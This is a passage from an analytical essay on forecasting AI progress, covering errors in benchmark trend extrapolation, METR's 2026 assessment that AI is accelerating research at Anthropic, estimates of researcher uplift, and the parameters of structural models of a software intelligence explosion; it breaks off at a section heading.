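The best forecast in the table and one of the worst were both for FrontierMath. The survey's respondents were almost exactly right about the end of 2025. Todd then forecast a lower score for a date one year later, and was still more optimistic than most of the panel. Todd had forecast a score of 97 per cent in 2030, but models came close to that level more than three years early.

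Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Progress on a test of robustness in image recognition was somewhat slower than the contest's forecasters expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as *AI 2027* predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, overestimated results on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, according to a review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

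Cotra's next forecast, a 50 per cent time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, was almost certainly too low. Its 20th percentile was 15 hours and its 80th about 40. In March, Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours. METR may not be able to measure a horizon that long, but by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

Forecasters did somewhat better on the 80 per cent time horizon. Most of Todd's panel expected three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached that in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which looked about right in October.

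### Noise, slope and missed acceleration

Chance affected the contest's first result. The score of 50.3 per cent on MATH came out on the day the forecasts fell due. If it had appeared a day later, the forecasters would have looked much better with the same understanding of AI.

Measurement errors matter too, but they can't explain the largest misses. ErnestScribbler estimates that errors in the human times could shift METR's horizons by 1.2 doublings, but change the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. An error in the level stays the same size however far ahead the forecast goes. A 10 per cent error in the slope adds about 0.1 doublings for each doubling in the forecast, so it would take 12 doublings, or 3.6 years at one doubling every 3.6 months, to match the error in the level. If the pace stayed constant, the level would therefore be the bigger problem for most practical forecasts.

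The doubling time did not stay constant. Cotra started from Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, about 13 months before the end of 2026. Doubling every seven months gives a horizon of about 17 hours by the end of 2026. Doubling every 3.6 months, the figure Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, gives about 59 hours, 3.4 times as much. Noise had a smaller effect. At the faster pace, Opus 4.6 should have had a horizon of about 8 hours, and METR measured 12, 1.5 times as much.

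A miss by a factor of 3.4 equals about a year of progress at the older pace. This is close to the typical error of 14 months for a forecast one year ahead, derived from the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, so neither the method nor the forecaster was unusually bad.

Forecasts from METR's January 2026 estimates depend heavily on the starting year. Over the roughly 300 days to late November, its trends since 2019, 2023 and 2024 give 1.5, 2.3 and 3.4 doublings. The November line, with a doubling time of 110 days, gives 2.7. The forecast would have been too low by a factor of 2.3 using the trend since 2019, too low by 1.4 using the trend since 2023, and too high by 1.6 using the trend since 2024. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks and the November line also covers older models. Still, the result differs from Farmer and Lafond's finding that the longest record gives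 the best forecast, which holds only if the drift is stable.

The ECI data show a similar change. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend and placed the bend in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A forecaster who kept the earlier slope would be 0.34 units too low a year after the bend. Using Ho and colleagues' conversion to task length, the forecast would be too low by a factor of 3.5, about the same as Cotra's error.

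Todd blames two mistakes for the low forecasts. The first was often choosing a figure halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster pace would last. The second was thinking in percentage points, although a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20.

The FrontierMath scores can be used to roughly separate the two. The record was 24 per cent at the end of 2024 and 40.7 per cent a year later. Extending a straight line in log-odds, the scale the S-curve implies, gives 60 per cent for the end of 2026. On that scale, moving from 32 to 60 per cent closes about a third of the gap to 94, and the other two-thirds came from faster progress than the year before.

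Missed acceleration therefore caused most of the large errors since 2024. It affected structural modelling as well as trend extrapolation. Lifland and colleagues, who use a structural model, described the pace that METR estimated in October 2026 as "very unexpected".

Forecasters could try to detect such changes sooner. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a doubling of the pace became detectable within two to three months if all models sped up and the data were moderately noisy. But the same method also reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that contained none. Suppose that the pace has really doubled in one case out of five and that the method always notices. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then only

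0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38) ≈ 0.40

A forecaster who switched to the faster trend at every alarm would be wrong more often than right, so Todd's halfway figures seem to have been more reasonable than they look in hindsight.

### Whether judgement improved on the trend

Cotra's forecast is the clearest case, because Cotra recorded what the plain trend implied before adjusting it. The trend gave a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised this to 24, which was in the right direction but only about a tenth of the way to 59 hours. Cotra did not adjust the ECI trend. The best score was 154, the index had been growing by 15.5 points a year, and the forecast was 169.

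In the 2025 survey, some forecasters made errors by letting other arguments override the trend. On Cybench, several argued that companies would be reluctant to report high cybersecurity scores, and some did not extrapolate earlier results at all. They underestimated the score by 20 points. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents pointed out that the tasks suited reasoning models and that companies were competing for high scores. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right, but the forecast was seven points too high.

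Forecasts based on judgement were least accurate where there was no data series to extend. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open maths problem as important as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving one by the end of 2027, partly because Todd expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

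The best case for judgement comes from the contest's second year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reviews a forecast that Steinhardt published in July 2022, based partly on overall trends and partly on a list of likely sources of improvement on MATH, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning. Steinhardt thought these sources could easily add 14 percentage points within a year. The actual gain was about 18 points, and the result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's full forecast. The list omitted one important source of improvement, the additional data that larger models usually train on. But it was specific enough that this omission could be identified afterwards, as a structural model should be.

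Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting world events, did less well in a separate tournament that year. Their first forecasts gave only a 5 per cent chance that the MATH score would exceed 55 per cent in 2024, but it reached 69.6 per cent by June 2023. They had not known about the result of 30 June 2022, which raised the record from 7 to 50 per cent, and knowing it would have helped them more than their general forecasting skill did.

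This record gives some support for adjusting a trend to account for a particular cause, but little for adjusting it because the result seems too high. It is not enough to show how much judgement improves forecasts in general. A fair test of that would score plain extrapolations and adjusted forecasts on the same long list of questions.

### An estimate of the useful range

How far a trend can be extrapolated depends mainly on how often the pace of progress changes. The ECI's slope roughly doubled in April 2024. In October 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was again about twice as fast as its historical rate, although the time-horizon trend did not clearly show a second change. If the pace changes at random, once every two and a half years on average, the chance of no change is 67 per cent over one year, 45 per cent over two and 14 per cent over five. Two changes are far too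 few to establish that rate, but they are the best evidence available for this period.

The error caused by a change in pace also grows with the length of the forecast. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the pace doubles halfway through the forecast period. A one-year forecast then misses six months of progress at the original pace, so its result is too low by a factor of about 3. The factor is about 10 for a two-year forecast and about 320 for a five-year forecast.

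On this evidence, a fitted trend works as a central forecast for about one year. The pace will probably hold, and if it doesn't, the error should be about as large as Cotra's. Between one and two years, the trend still gives a useful range, but a forecaster should widen it, especially on the fast side unless the benchmark is near its maximum score. Beyond two years, the pace is more likely than not to have changed, and the forecast depends more on the choice of curve than on the data.

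A benchmark trend cannot be extended as far ahead when it is used to forecast anything other than the benchmark itself. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated 80 per cent horizons with data on work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. If those ratios stayed constant, horizons on internal work would trail the extrapolations by about a year and a half. But between June and October 2026, horizons on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, so the delay was getting longer.

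It is therefore reasonable to extrapolate the trend on METR's tasks from a horizon of 16 hours to one working month, which would take about a year at the recent pace, but not to a horizon of 125 years.

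## Whether AI-assisted research is changing the trend

Trend extrapolation can still work after a benchmark trend speeds up. If a company finds a better training method, the line becomes steeper, and a forecaster can fit a new one. But if AI is speeding up AI research, the slope depends on how capable AI already is, so it keeps changing as models improve. A forecaster who refits the line every year will then always be using an outdated slope. Structural models include this mechanism, but their forecasts will be badly wrong if the speed-up has some other cause.

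Until late 2026, outsiders could say little about the cause of any acceleration in AI progress, because AI companies keep most of the relevant data private. Epoch AI had found signs of acceleration by comparing fitted curves, but this method can't identify the cause.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in about as much work as two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), says they also saw figures on reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic did not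 pay METR but gave it free use of its models. METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 it has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The earlier pace was already high, since the slope of Epoch AI's own index had roughly doubled in April 2024.

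METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. Speed-ups multiply, so 80 per cent of a doubling, measured on a logarithmic scale, is a factor of 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74, and other causes account for the remaining factor of 1.15. The figure of 1.74 is close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's estimates.

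Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret it. Publishing the evidence might therefore not have settled the question, but other researchers could have proposed their own interpretations.

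Anthropic was more confident in public than in private that the speed-up from AI was below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up but put it below a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

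### Other explanations for the faster pace

More computing power is the most obvious alternative. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports. But companies also use chips to test ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this research compute deserves much of the credit. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

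pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, so their company has a strong incentive to give them K times as much computing power. Research labour then accounts for 55 per cent of the combined gain and computing power for 45 per cent. Multiplying METR's 80 per cent by labour's 55 per cent attributes 44 per cent of the whole acceleration to AI, or a factor of 2^0.44 ≈ 1.36 instead of 1.74.

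The argument depends on how much research compute Anthropic added, which is not public. If the company raised it only by the square root of K, AI's share would be 57 per cent. One could also credit AI with all of this gain, because the extra chips would have been less useful without it. But the distinction between AI's contribution and that of the extra chips matters for a forecast. Once a company has moved all the chips it can from other work to research, its research compute can grow no faster than its total supply.

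Reinforcement learning could produce a similar temporary boost. Popst suggests in a forum comment that companies are rapidly expanding expensive training methods that started from a very low base. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent of a company's training compute and its share grows tenfold a year. After two years it would use all the compute, and could then grow only as fast as the total. Models would improve unusually fast for those two years and more slowly after that.

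Popst also points out that the ECI began to rise faster at least 18 months before AI could have helped researchers much with their coding. This is a good reason to doubt that AI caused the 2024 acceleration. It is a weaker objection to METR's result, because METR's baseline starts in March 2024 and so already includes most of that faster period. METR, which also saw data on reinforcement learning, thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80 per cent figure refers only to the pace in autumn 2026.

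Tuning to benchmarks could distort the comparison in either direction. METR offers two explanations for why the factor falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores would make the pooled figure less reliable. The comparison also depends on the mix of tests. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks (those in which a model acts over many steps), while progress in maths has more influence on Epoch AI's index. A speed-up in coding alone would raise the AECI more than Epoch AI's index, but it would also speed up research more than a gain in maths.

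The results also depend on whether the analysis includes models that Anthropic uses internally but has not released. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. An unusually large model could explain one jump. Including the internal models makes this interpretation hard to defend and raises the estimated factor from about 1.7 to 1.9.

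However, trends that include internal models can be misleading if the dates are not comparable. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally about six weeks before announcing it. If a chart used release dates for older models and the start of internal use for the newest, it would count 58 weeks of progress as 52. Correcting that would lower an estimated speedup factor of 1.9 to 1.7.

The public evidence makes it likely that progress at Anthropic sped up, but only weakly supports the 80 per cent figure. The explanations should be easier to tell apart in 2027. If the speed-up came mainly from moving chips or expanding reinforcement learning, the pace should level off or fall, whereas AI that keeps improving at research should push it higher.

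### How much faster researchers work

Another way to test METR's guess is to ask how much AI helps individual researchers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a labour uplift of 4 to mean that a company would be indifferent between having its AI tools and having staff who had no AI but could work four hours, without tiring, for every hour that passes. The uplift must cover everything they do, including thinking and meetings. An uplift of 4 is worth more than quadrupling the staff, because four people have to coordinate and can't always divide a task between them.

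Randomised trials would be the best way to measure uplift, but they have become hard to run. In METR's trial, more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Participants who ran several AI agents at once could not reliably say how long each task took. METR (2026) therefore treats its data as only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up has grown since early 2025.

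A newer design avoids asking anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is a large gain from a change of model within one year. But the study was a pilot with a single task whose result a computer can measure, and it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with having no AI.

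Surveys are easier to run but rely on people's guesses. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. They estimated that they worked three times as fast, but that the value of their work had risen only by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded. The figures differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as a dashboard that takes minutes to build but hardly matters to the project.

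Even the estimates of value may be too high. In METR's 2025 trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two of the questions about value. METR could examine public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

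Anthropic's surveys have further weaknesses. The rise in uplift it reported, from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026, compares the median for 30 of its heaviest Claude Code users with an average from a later poll. METR (2026) had already judged that the survey in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. By November, staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12.

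### What eight times as much code implies

Merged code, meaning code that a team has accepted into its shared projects, can be counted without relying on anyone's impression. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

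Kwa calculated what the figure would mean for research. In the simplest version, research output depends on code and on other work, such as planning experiments:

output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

If AI multiplies the amount of code by M and leaves the other work unchanged, output rises by a factor of M^β, where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the factor is √8 ≈ 2.8.

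The uplift hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work. If the two are poor substitutes, researchers have little use for more code, so for them to write eight times as much, AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast. They then spend only 17 per cent of their time coding, and the uplift is 2.75. If the two are good substitutes, researchers spend 83 per cent of their time coding and do it 4.8 times as fast, and the uplift is 2.91.

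The quality of the code matters more. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI. Kwa gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1 after allowing for that and for AI helping less with the most important code. AI may also have made other work faster, which would raise the figure again. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

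### Why labour uplift is larger than the gain in progress

An uplift of 2.5 speeds up AI progress by a factor of less than 2.5, because researchers' labour is only one input. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what doubling the overall pace of progress would require. Part of that progress comes from growth in training compute, which AI assistance doesn't speed up, so software must improve more than twice as fast. Software progress depends on computing power for experiments as well as on labour, so labour must speed up even more.

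The growth rates in Kwa's eight-parameter model can serve as an example. Training compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, which on a logarithmic scale makes 37 per cent of progress come from compute and 63 per cent from software. If labour and experiments matter equally, a labour uplift of U makes software progress √U times as fast. The overall speed-up is then

0.37 + 0.63 × √U

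For U = 1.7 this gives 1.19, so researchers who are 70 per cent more productive make overall progress only 19 per cent faster. U has to be about 4.5 for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, and 6.7 for it to be twice as fast. Cotra's range for a doubling is 4 to 9, though she thinks the uplift needed today may be nearer 10, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner and labour must then keep speeding up to hold the new pace. Kwa gives only 3.5, but that is the uplift needed to double the pace of research alone, without the separate contribution of training compute.

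The same formula puts the different estimates of uplift on one scale:

| Estimate | Labour uplift | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey of technical workers, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Kwa, from merged code, second quarter of 2026 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Informal reports from Anthropic's staff, November 2026 | 12 | 2.5 |

The speed-ups are rough and probably somewhat too high, because the formula ignores that easy ideas get used up. The factor of 1.7 attributed to AI lies between Kwa's estimate for the spring and what staff reported in the autumn, so it is plausible if AI's help grew quickly in between, as the comparison of Opus 4.6 with Fable 5 suggests it might have. The factor of 1.36 from Tadepalli's argument fits Kwa's estimate at least as well.

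### What forecasters had expected

In August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot study in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration. This meant that effective compute would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

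The researchers then asked how the answers would change if AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5 and 18 per cent, so most of the disagreement between the groups disappeared. Good scores on day-long research tasks would have changed the answers little, because many participants already expected them. METR calls the results only suggestive because there were few participants and they disagreed widely.

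METR's assessment found that the pace had doubled, but it covered one company over one year and used a different measure, so it doesn't settle this forecast. However, its baseline is the fast period after March 2024, so the pace may be closer to three times that of 2018 to 2024 than the doubling suggests.

Forecasters who had much more recent data were surprised too. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In August, the AI Futures Model had put the chance of a 1.7 speed-up by November below 4 per cent, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

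Kokotajlo's August inputs help explain the miss, because they imply a coding uplift of only about 2.5 in November. If coding is half of the work, that gives a labour uplift of 1.6 and an overall speed-up of just under 1.2. Reaching a speed-up of 1.7 through coding alone would require a coding uplift of about 20, Kokotajlo's threshold for an Automated Coder. The full model also allows for AI improving the choice of experiments, but the August forecast would still have needed AI to be far more useful than the forecasters believed.

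In August, the AI Futures Project estimated when an Automated Coder would arrive in three ways, using coding uplift, time horizons and the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. All three gave similar dates, which the forecasters saw as a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts were robust. But all three fed into the same model, and its data on computing power and staff had last been updated in December 2025. The forecasters also judged in August that the world was moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. In November, they calculated from METR's estimates that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of that scenario.

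### The extrapolations after METR's assessment

The simple extrapolations that Lifland and colleagues made alongside their filtered model gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. The straight-line extension of research taste assumes the present pace continues without increasing. It gives July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the parameters.

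The method based on ECI points also gives two dates: December 2027 if staff have reported their uplift accurately, and July if AI provided no meaningful help a year ago, so that the whole speed-up is new. Two other methods rely directly on Anthropic's data. The one based on its chart of automated research tasks gives late 2027, and the one based on the uplift its staff report gives mid-2028.

Lifland and colleagues also consulted a small model by Tom Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if software can keep accelerating without more chips. A Superhuman AI Researcher would then arrive sometime in 2027. This date is weaker evidence than the others because it assumes that software can keep accelerating this way, which is one of the main points of dispute about feedback.

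Most of these methods leave out any further speed-up from automation and still give dates in 2027 or 2028, so someone who doubts that AI progress will feed on itself can reach an early date by assuming that the recent pace lasts. A slower pace would delay the date, but not by decades. If the remaining progress takes ten months at 1.9 times the old rate, and so ends in September 2027, it would take about 14 months at 1.4 times the old rate and 17 months at 1.1 times.

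The agreement is weak evidence that the estimated distance is right. The methods rely heavily on METR's assessment of one company and on that company's own data, and the same small group chose the thresholds. If staff overestimate how much AI helps them, at least two of the dates shift in the same direction. The AECI measures performance on well-specified tasks, whereas a Superhuman AI Researcher must also choose worthwhile questions and recognise misleading results. According to the AI Futures Project, early tests by P-Zero Research found that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, but only on tasks with verifiable answers. If AI is further behind experts on less tidy problems, all the extrapolations underestimate the remaining distance, and measuring the present pace more accurately would not correct them.

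## What a structural forecast of AI would need

An accurate measure of today's pace gives a structural model a better starting point, but the forecast also depends on the model's equations and on what AI companies do next. The comparison with climate science makes AI forecasting look more mature than it is in both respects.

Climate models obey conservation laws, so if the simulated Earth absorbs more energy than it gives off, a modeller can check that the extra heat is accounted for. No comparable law determines how much a year of research improves software. AI forecasters borrowed their growth equation from economists, who wrote it for whole economies, where the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill (2025) warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that forecasters now apply it to inputs that might grow by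 orders of magnitude within a few years.

AI forecasters also have a much shorter record to work from than climate modellers, whose thermometer readings go back to the 19th century. AI has done a noticeable share of AI research only since about 2025. Most structural forecasts of AI also come from a few small groups that share data and equations, whereas dozens of centres build climate models.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

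Unlike a storm forecast, an AI forecast can change what it predicts, because AI companies, investors and governments read it and may act on it. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting an early date can attract money and talent, which brings the date closer, while forecasting a late one can reduce investment. They quote Gordon Moore's remark that his law became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every chip company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace.

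An invented example shows how this affects a forecaster's record. Suppose that a forecaster announces that a milestone is F years away, and that an earlier date attracts more investment, so that the actual time is

Y = 3 + 0.4 × F

Announcing five years is exactly right. Announcing two years gives 3.8, so the forecast is wrong but has pulled the milestone towards itself. Now suppose that governments respond to early dates with restrictions, and the actual time is

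Y = 7 − 0.4 × F

Five years is right again, but announcing two years now gives 6.2. The forecaster looks badly wrong, partly because people took the warning seriously.

A forecast that gives a date for each possible path of computing power is easier to score fairly, because a critic can judge the date it gave for the path that companies actually took.

### Early climate models as a precedent

Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasting to early climate projection or modelling for future pandemics. In these fields the stakes are high, researchers understand the causes poorly, and the events are too rare for researchers to check their forecasts regularly.

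One reply is that early climate models were useful while they were still crude. In 1979, a panel led by Jule Charney used models from only two research groups to estimate how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. It put the figure near 3 °C, with a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021, after four decades of work on much larger models, was also 3 °C.

This precedent is a good reason not to dismiss a model because it is simple. But Charney's panel could rely on the physics of radiation to calculate how much extra heat carbon dioxide traps. Its uncertainty was about how the climate responds to that heat. Structural models of AI have no component as well tested as that physics, so their most important parameters have to come from measurement.

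### Estimating the returns to research

Whether software progress can accelerate without more chips depends largely on r, the returns to research. Ho and Whitfill estimate r in two ways. When they measure research effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates are above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the uncertainty is large and their range of estimates extends below 1.

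Their second method uses OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers from late 2022 to 2025. It divides the growth of software efficiency by the growth of the inputs:

r = g_A / (ε × g_K + (1 − ε) × g_L)

Here g_A, g_K and g_L are the yearly growth rates of software efficiency, computing power and staff on a logarithmic scale, and ε is the weight of computing power in research. With their values of 1.1, 1.3, 0.85 and 0.67,

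r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This estimate is just below the threshold of 1. It also assumes that researchers and computing power grow together. If AI supplies more and more labour while the number of chips stays fixed, only labour's weight of 0.33 counts, and the estimate falls to about 0.3. Ho and Whitfill note that this correction puts all their estimates below 1. For this one to reach 1, software efficiency would have had to grow about 30-fold a year, rather than the threefold they assume.

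The value of ε, 0.67, is the average of two estimates of computing power's share of spending, based on OpenAI's budget for 2024. The first uses about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which gives 59 per cent. The second counts only research staff, but includes their equity and a wider range of research costs, which gives about 75 per cent. A spending share is a valid estimate of ε only if markets are competitive, which is doubtful when one company, Nvidia, sells most of the chips.

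Language models use ideas from computer vision and from universities, but neither measure of effort properly counts the work behind those ideas. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies have, so including it would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill also have only an average growth rate for software, so they must assume steady progress.

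*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that existing estimates leave out a relevant kind of efficiency. They measure how much less computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. But the number of AI researchers a company can run also depends on how efficiently it runs models after training, and the returns to research on that efficiency may be different.

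Growth in computing power may also have produced some of the gains that these estimates attribute to research. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. With only small computers, researchers would have gained much less from finding it. If many improvements are like this, the past value of r is too high for a future in which chips stay fixed.

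Even a good estimate of r would leave out part of what AI changes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology. The same chips can do more AI research, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. Each effect has its own parameter, and data from years when people did nearly all the research contain little information about the second parameter.

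### Can labour replace computing power?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour and computing power replace each other. Economists express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ. When computing power becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, a company that keeps its costs down will use σ per cent more of it per researcher. Therefore

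log(K/H) = σ × log(w/p) + constant

where K is research compute, H the number of staff, w the wage and p the price of computing power. If σ is above 1, AI labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress. It is related to the ρ of the earlier bottleneck formula by σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

The data consisted of 27 company-year observations covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper and companies used far more of it per employee. This gave an estimated elasticity of substitution of σ = 2.58, so computing power and labour seemed to replace each other easily.

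Whitfill and Wu then allowed for larger models needing larger experiments. In this version, the second input is the number of experiments at close to the scale of the company's best models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

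The second result is especially fragile. The researchers had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, which makes it hard to learn from the data how a company responds when that number changes. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". They also guessed some of the wages, and their staff numbers include people who do no research.

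Whether r matters at all depends on which of the two results holds. If labour and computing power can easily replace each other, a software intelligence explosion requires r above 1. In the intermediate Cobb-Douglas case, r multiplied by labour's weight must be above 1. If extra labour is of little use without experiments, no value of r is high enough unless new ideas become easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

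Better data on ordinary research teams would not settle this easily. The table uses the bottleneck formula to show how much research output rises when labour increases, with computing power fixed and the two inputs starting out equally important:

| How well labour replaces computing power | 2 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly (ρ = 1) | 1.50 | 5.5 | 51 | No limit |
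| Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| Fairly poorly (ρ = −0.2) | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6 | 32 |
| Poorly (ρ = −1) | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a substitution parameter of −0.2, which limits the gain from adding labour alone to a factor of about 30. With twice the labour, the gain differs from the Cobb-Douglas prediction by about 1 per cent, which no experiment on a few dozen teams would detect. With a hundred times the labour, the gain is a factor of 6, compared with 10 under Cobb-Douglas.

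*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes three ways to collect better data. Companies could randomly give research teams different amounts of staff and computing power, which would be expensive. Varying AI labour instead of staff would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

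Judging by the table, the second option has an advantage besides saving money. A company can let a team run a hundred times as many AI agents, though it couldn't give the team a hundred times its usual staff, and the cases are easiest to tell apart at such ratios. The managers' survey could at most rule out the extremes.

### A parameter worth 22 years

According to METR, changing just one parameter of the original AI Futures Model can move the forecast date of the first Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050. That parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last.

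Present measurements are too imprecise to determine how much shorter, if at all, each doubling time is than the last, yet this matters a great deal over 15 doublings. If the first doubling takes four months, all 15 take five years at a constant pace, but less than three years if each takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

A credible forecast should show how much its predicted date changes when each parameter varies across its plausible range. Readers could then see which measurement would narrow the forecast most, and modellers would know which data to ask companies for.

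### Inputs from inside the companies

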